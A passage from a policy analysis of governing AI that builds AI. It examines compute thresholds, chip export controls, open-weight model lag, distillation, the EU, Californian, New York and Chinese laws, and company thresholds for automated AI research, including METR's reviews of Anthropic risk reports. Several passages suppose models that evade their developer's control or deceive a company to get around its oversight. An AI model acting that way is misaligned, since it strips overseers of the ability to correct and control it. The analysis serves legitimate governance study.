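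The vagueness argument is strong against a ban on all use of AI in AI design, because anyone could easily replace a forbidden tool with a slightly different one. It is much weaker against a rule for frontier developers, because such a rule may not need to define general AI. A law could select companies by their training compute and exempt models that plainly do one kind of task. Disputes about generality would then affect only the few developers who claimed the exemption, and a developer wrongly denied it, such as the maker of a weather model, would face some extra paperwork.

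Preventing a closed loop at those companies depends on another vague term, "human review". A company could keep its compute, general-purpose models and automated research by having one employee approve a thousand changes an hour. That would cost far less than training a smaller model, and it would satisfy any law that requires a person's approval but sets no standard for how carefully the person must check.

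## How widely compute and know-how are spread, and what export controls changed

The sceptics' second premise is that the compute and knowledge needed to build AI with AI are widely available. This is true for a small design search, but far fewer organisations have enough chips to train a frontier model, and fewer still can also run the thousands of experiments behind one. Know-how spreads more easily than chips. American limits on chip sales to China, which began in 2022, give some evidence of how far skilled developers can get when chips are scarce.

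### Compute for a search, a training run and a research programme

Anyone can buy or rent the hardware for a small search. The GPU time for one PostTrainBench run costs about $30. Ordinary computers can also run increasingly good models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A government would have to confiscate gaming computers to take this kind of compute away.

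Training a frontier model takes far more. Suppose the main run needs 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. The run then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one chip

or about 2.9 million days. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent comes to about $140 million, which many large companies and most governments could pay.

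The experiments cost more than the run itself. If a research team runs 1,000 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as the final run, together they need ten times as much compute as that run. That would take 290,000 H100s for 100 days and cost about $1.4 billion. The proportion is realistic, since one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

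Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same total speed:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
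| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 chips, too few for the research programme in the example. Two years later it had 17 times as many. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest ran models for customers. A newcomer with 29,000 chips could therefore carry out one large training run but not the research behind it.

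### Who owns the chips and who makes them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share includes chips these companies rent to others and chips that run Google's and Meta's search and advertising systems, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

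A regulator who wanted to know who was training large models could start with these five companies' records. But frontier developers are not their only customers. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute is not used by the leading developers, so a new developer with enough money could rent a large cluster instead of building one. This may become harder because the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's, and they may use a much larger share of it within a few years.

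The chips are also concentrated in one country. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI traced the chips through customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

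A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot. The capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, so it grows tenfold in two and a half years. At that rate, a country with a steady 10% share of new capacity would add as much each quarter as the whole world did two and a half years earlier. Concentration therefore keeps countries with small shares behind the leaders, but they can still reach any given level of compute later if this growth continues and they keep their share.

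Chip production is much more concentrated than ownership. A factory makes the processor, and a packaging plant then joins it to stacks of very fast memory. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors and controls essentially all of the packaging method that leading AI chips use. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

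Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Most of the remaining advanced processors go into other products, such as phones. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on how many AI chips companies could make. By monitoring them, officials could also count nearly all new AI chips without tracking the much larger trade in other electronics.

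### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Know-how has no customs records, so researchers measure it indirectly, by how long other developers take to match the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, started from the day a developer published a model's weights and looked back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. The gap between the two dates is the lag:

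| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta, United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek, China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot, China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot, China | 64 days |
| Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon, United States | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Moonshot began selling access to the model 12 days before publishing the weights, so the company itself needed only about 52 days to match its rival. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model second in the world at launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5.

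Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, it found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older Chinese models and reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

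The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that combines 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident. If so, public benchmarks make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

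It is also hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. The same post found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag was widest, at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and had since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. These results may both be right, because DeepSeek released the two models only a month apart. V3 was a conventional language model, while DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length, a method that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. A trend based on a handful of releases is not very reliable when one release can change the lag by several months.

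All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the followers are probably further behind the frontier than these figures show.

A model's weights also contain only part of the know-how. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a capable research assistant but not the means to train its successor. The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a laptop. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 14 H100s. A university department or a small company could afford that many GPUs.

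A model half a year behind the leading ones can still be powerful enough to do serious harm. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six versions whose users had not yet received the fixes. It did this without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Researchers could not get the same result with the Chrome browser. A government trying to stop this ability from spreading would have had only a few months to act after the first proprietary model acquired it.

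### Published research on self-improvement

Methods for getting AI to improve AI are spreading through the open literature too. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026. In the subset they used to measure growth, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. They caution that their search favoured recent papers and busy topics. Only 139 of the papers were about automating research or discovering programs. Most of the others covered more limited tasks, such as getting a model to revise its answers, train on its own data or grade its own work.

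In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a plan for going further, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they see self-improvement as a possible answer to the rising cost of developing models. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes their five levels:

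1. AI carries out improvements that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what to learn next.
4. AI decides how to adapt after its release.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 papers by level. About three quarters belonged to the first two levels, and 29 papers (5.9%) reached the fifth. A paper can reach level five if it describes a system that lets an AI change how it improves, even if the gains soon stop. The researchers treat lasting gains over several generations of models as an open problem. People may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release at level five, so it isn't necessarily a closed loop.

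The roadmap supports the sceptics on one point. The main ideas are public, and researchers in several countries are working on them, so a rule that relied on keeping the ideas secret would come too late. But the ideas are the easiest part to obtain. The roadmap predicts the fastest progress in coding, where a test gives an answer at once, and slower progress where feedback is expensive, as it is with large training runs. Few organisations have the chips for those runs.

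### How a compute threshold erodes

Better algorithms gradually reduce the number of chips needed. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take

*C* / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The requirement falls to a tenth after log 10 / log *g* years. At the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. In the earlier example, the number of H100s for a 100-day run would fall from 29,000 to 2,900, and the rent from $140 million to $14 million. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer cover it.

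The timing depends heavily on the rate, and estimates vary widely:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Years until the capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small-scale training is the slowest. If it is right for developers with few chips, a threshold would erode more slowly for them than the threefold rate suggests.

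*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the same efficiency gains also improve the most advanced models. It distinguishes an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer achieve more with the compute it has. Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another can use 10²⁵. After efficiency grows tenfold, the smaller developer can train a model as good as the larger one's is now. The larger one can by then train a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. It still has ten times the compute, and it will normally be the first to discover any new and dangerous ability.

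This is a good reason to focus supervision on the developers with the most compute. Officials would see what others will be able to do a year or two later, and would have time to prepare defences. Such supervision helps much less if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability that has no defence, because followers will eventually reach that level too. The argument also assumes that both developers have the same algorithms. A leader gets further ahead if it keeps its best methods secret, and a follower catches up if it copies them or invents better ones.

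### What the United States restricted

Export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on limiting compute. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including the H100, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips.

The first rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but exchanged data more slowly. The department extended its rule to the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory made it useful for running finished models.

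The government then restricted sales to China of advanced memory in December 2024 and of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but in July it said it would allow H20 sales. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to vetted Chinese buyers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is at least as powerful as the H100, which the original rule had kept out of China.

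### What Chinese developers achieved

DeepSeek's results are often cited as proof that the controls failed. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) states that V3's final training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. The model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used in the earlier example.

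DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but it does not show that a developer can do without advanced chips. The company used H800s, which calculated about as fast as H100s and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The $5.6 million cost figure also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself noted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

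Moonshot's recent models are stronger evidence against the controls, because they came out almost four years after the first rule. By Raschka's figures, the lag of the leading Chinese models fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64. It should have grown if the chip shortage had been getting steadily worse for Chinese developers.

However, even a severe shortage of chips might add only a few months to the lag. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025, and algorithms triple in efficiency. The leaders' effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. A developer with the same algorithms but only a fraction 1/*k* of the leaders' compute is behind by

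log *k* / log 12 years

That works out to a lag of 3.3 months with half the compute, 6.7 months with a quarter and 11 months with a tenth. We would therefore expect a three-month lag from a developer with about half the leaders' training compute, or from one with much less that made up for it in some other way. We can't tell from the lag alone which describes Moonshot.

The lag depends on more than chips. Amazon faces no export controls and is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet its model Ergo was almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro when each came out.

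### Smuggling and rented chips

Some chips also reached China despite the controls. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, since smugglers have a reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but not the arrival from Chinese ones. There are also innocent explanations, such as how countries record trade. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries usually record where they went first, so servers that travelled through a third country could appear in only one set of figures.

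If smuggled chips account for the whole $3.2 billion, and each cost $40,000 including its share of a server, then about 80,000 were smuggled. That would be more than enough for two of the example's 100-day training runs at once, but only about 7% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Smuggling on this scale could supply enough chips to train a frontier-sized model, but could hardly support a research programme as large as those of the leading American companies. Malaysia may be only one of several smuggling routes.

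Chinese companies can also get around a shortage at home by legally renting chips in other countries. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company and leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures, so China's developers have access to more compute than the usual statistics suggest.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials also attribute China's progress to distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation is cheap. Willison's price comparison implies that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens of output, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $40,000. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the stronger model runs on its owner's chips.

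In September 2026 three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended the practice in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

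An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one of several factors. The official's government has an interest in playing down Chinese engineering, and people close to the companies have an interest in playing it up. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored all but one of its American rivals at launch. But it could have saved Moonshot much of the compute needed for experiments and for generating training data.

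If Chinese developers depend on distillation, a pause at the leading American companies would slow them too, because they would have no better answers to learn from. American companies could also slow them by detecting and closing the accounts that collect answers in bulk. If Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research, they would carry on during a pause and might overtake the leaders within months.

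### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them. There is no similar country to compare with, since China is the only large AI power under such controls. The rules changed almost every year, and companies had time to stockpile chips before each change. Distillation, Chinese subsidies, cheap electricity and a large supply of skilled engineers also affected China's progress over the same period.

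The controls slow Chinese developers' research, but they may also counteract this effect by giving those developers a reason to use chips more efficiently and giving Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market. Efficiency gains could come within months, while a competitive chip industry would take many years to build. An assessment in 2026 may therefore miss much of the policy's long-run downside.

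The export controls have most clearly affected the chips themselves. Epoch AI attributes the low average power of China's chips partly to the controls. A country can train one very good model with a modest share of the world's compute, but it needs much more to run thousands of experiments and a large number of AI agents. The controls may therefore slow AI R&D automation in China more than the ranking of its best models suggests, especially if researchers cannot easily make up for missing experiments with more labour. No one has yet published data that would test this.

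### The case for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. They give four reasons:

1. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
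2. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold.
3. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and know how fast each type is.
4. A small number of companies control its production.

The evidence since 2024 supports the last two points best. Epoch AI has counted most of the world's AI chips using company accounts, analysts' estimates and customs records. Its margins of error are wide, particularly for Google DeepMind, but a government could demand the exact figures. Production is as concentrated as Sastry and colleagues described. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together limit the supply of advanced AI chips to almost anyone, which answers the sceptics' objection that one country's cooperation would achieve little.

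Export controls have worked less well at excluding China. They reduced its share of the world's compute, but Chinese developers still got enough chips to follow a few months behind. The controls were also harder to enforce than most rules would be, because the Chinese government opposed them. If the United States and China both wanted to enforce a rule, smugglers would have far fewer places to take the chips.

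Larger computing clusters are easier to detect because they use more power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips do. The 29,000 chips in the example would need about 40 megawatts, which is roughly the consumption of 32,000 American homes and difficult to hide from a power company. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same capability would take 4 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres use. The research programme behind a frontier model would remain detectable for longer as efficiency improves, since it takes ten times as much compute as the final run.

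Sastry and colleagues warn that rules on compute can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they would exempt small-scale computing. That exemption would cover nearly all the narrow search programs on which the sceptics base their argument, from AlphaDev to an amateur's copy of AlphaEvolve.

Limits on chip supply also do little to restrain a company that already has a million chips. It could move towards a closed loop without buying more, by giving its agents more of the work. Its power use and chip count would look much the same from outside whether people or AI had chosen the experiments. To tell the difference, an inspector would need access to the company's records or a way to verify what its chips were computing.

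## What laws and company rules now require

The main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and China do not forbid using AI to build AI. Most of their requirements apply to companies that train or sell very large models, and concern a model's dangers more than how it was made. California and New York also require reports about models that a company uses only internally. The leading developers have set thresholds for AI R&D automation in voluntary policies, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its own.

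### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 29,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would reach that figure in ten days. A provider can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

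The Act's list of duties does not mention AI research, but the Code of Practice does. Providers can sign this 2025 document to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the Code's description of this risk includes models that create or improve other AI without human direction. When signatories look for other systemic risks, they should consider a list of capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research.

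The Code comes closer to a prohibition than the Act does. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one that trusted its safeguards could run a closed loop without breaking the Code.

The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Together with the exclusion for research before release, this exemption could leave a model used only to build its successor outside the Act. The Commission has not clearly settled whether it does.

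*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, does not include AI research.

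### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

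A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

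New York's similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state softened it in March 2026. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million and each later one $3 million, a tenth of the original limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

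| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

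These fines are small for a frontier developer. A 100-day training run with $140 million in rent costs about $1 million every 17 hours. The duty to file reports may still influence companies, because a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity and might force them to disclose documents.

New York's law prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the law's only real prohibition, and it applies during development, well before any release. But the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and some contacts, so a company could file it and then automate all its research.

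Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
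- evade the control of its developer or user.

A closed loop that a company starts on purpose is not in itself a reportable incident, since the AI is doing what the company wants. The company would have to report an incident if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would not have that duty if the model openly followed instructions to design a successor, even a much more dangerous one.

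### Federal policy and the threat to state laws

The US government briefly had its own reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, including runs still under way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Congress had not filled the resulting gap when California passed SB 53.

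In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) discusses New York's law in the context of this dispute. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

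A federal law could replace state laws without weakening supervision. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their rules on internal use, American officials would lose their best legal source of information about how companies use unreleased models.

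### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company could automate its research internally without being subject to them.

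China's trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, apply to research. They require an outside panel of experts to check certain projects, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose a risk to safety or health. An official could argue that a closed loop of AI designing AI is such a system. However, the rule seems to have been written for systems such as medical or industrial controllers, and a company could reply that an AI research cluster is not a dangerous setting.

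### Four uses of AI under these laws

Suppose a large developer sells frontier models in Europe and the United States and uses AI in one of four ways to build its next model. The table shows the duties it would have in each case, assuming it has signed the European Code and New York's law is in force.

| Use of AI | European Union | California and New York | China, if done there |
|---|---|---|---|
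| A program searches for the best training settings | None | None | None |
| A frontier model proposes faster kernels, as in AlphaEvolve | The model's existing duties, with nothing extra for the search | Framework and summaries must cover risks from internal use | None |
| An agent writes training code and people review it | Risk assessment should consider the model's ability to automate AI research | The same as for kernels | None |
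| A closed loop | Company must assess loss of control, and stop if it judges the risk unacceptable | The same as for kernels, plus an incident report if the model dangerously deceives the company | Possibly an ethics review |

None of these laws forbids any of the four outright. They don't cover the search for training settings at all, because the search program is not a general-purpose model. The company would still have duties for the large model it trained with those settings.

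California and New York laws impose almost the same duties on a company whether people review its AI agent's code or the agent works in a closed loop. If the engineer who reads the agent's code leaves and nobody replaces her, the company may have moved to a closed loop, but neither state's law would require a special notice or permission. Officials might learn of the change from the next quarterly summary, if the company thought it affected catastrophic risk.

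Under the state laws, a developer's duties depend more on its size than on what it does. A university laboratory or an amateur who ran a closed loop on a small open-weight model would have no duties. This gap is serious only for a regulator who wants to stop all AI-assisted AI design.

### Thresholds in company policies

The companies' own policies refer to AI R&D automation much more directly. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for what the company calls dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra summarises its two conditions:

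1. Anthropic observes, or expects, that its models' overall abilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms the best research scientists, or new generations of models arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

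Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

The consequences of these policies differ more than the definitions. At "High", OpenAI must protect the model's weights against theft. At "Critical", it must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at each level and reviews the safety case before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described a milder consequence, in which the company would have to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that its model could not automate research.

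Only OpenAI's "Critical" level is close to a rule against a closed loop, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate. It could also change the rule, and such changes can happen quickly. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

A threshold based on speed is also different from one based on human control. A company could double its pace and cross Anthropic's threshold even if its staff carefully reviewed everything, while a fully automated research process that made slow progress would stay under it. Speed can at least be measured roughly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One thought that the more concrete the line is, the less it relates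 to the danger of an intelligence explosion.

SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework includes a promise to halt at some level of automation, the state can fine the company for breaking that promise. But the law does not require the promise, and a company can remove it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

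### METR's review of the February risk report

Before adopting its current threshold, Anthropic asked whether its models could replace junior researchers. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, and therefore could not automate research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the evidence for this.

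Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", even though a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

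Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it warned that questioning only the people with worrying answers could bias the result. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule the danger in or out, and they were asked which abilities "we don't expect to see".

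METR's most important objection was to the argument itself, because AI that cannot do all the work might still do enough to make progress dangerously fast. For example, AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. The entry-level test could miss much of that acceleration.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. METR had found the model limited in its own tests, and customers had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from customer use exists only for models already on the market, so it cannot support a decision about whether to start using a new model internally.

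### From a warning in July to a declaration in November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold for AI R&D among the changes since February. A threshold based on the pace of progress can detect acceleration before full automation, which answers METR's main objection. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in that rating because its best tests no longer distinguished between models.

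In November, METR published a review of that section of the report, based on far more access than it had in the spring. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Both can be true, because research can move twice as fast as before while the resulting models still lack the skills or the opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

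On 2 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it might soon meet its threshold for AI significantly accelerating research and development, but had not found that any current model met it (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in an update filed on 10 November, Anthropic now considered the threshold met, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

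The word "expects" in the policy means that Anthropic can reach its threshold through a forecast about its research, even if no existing model has crossed it. This is useful for an early warning, because measurements only show past progress, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement. In August, Anthropic was close enough to a doubling that a slightly more pessimistic forecast could have triggered the threshold three months earlier.

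The declaration appeared in a document for investors, possibly because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, and investors would want to know about new limits on how Anthropic develops its products. So far, investor-protection laws have produced clearer public information about AI R&D automation than AI safety laws, under which reports on internal use are secret.

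杨 reports that Anthropic's filing of 2 November also said it had no plans for a closed loop, in which Claude would design and build new frontier models without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if this became technically possible. Anthropic was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. The July version of the policy was still current on 2 December, so this intention was not yet a company rule.

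The terms of METR's access also changed during the year. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review. It had the same power in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report, and Anthropic neither vetoed it nor made any redactions. For the two November documents, including METR's assessment of the acceleration, Anthropic could only redact non-public information. Outsiders therefore got a more independent verdict, though the redactions hid much of the evidence behind it.

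### Models that never reach the public

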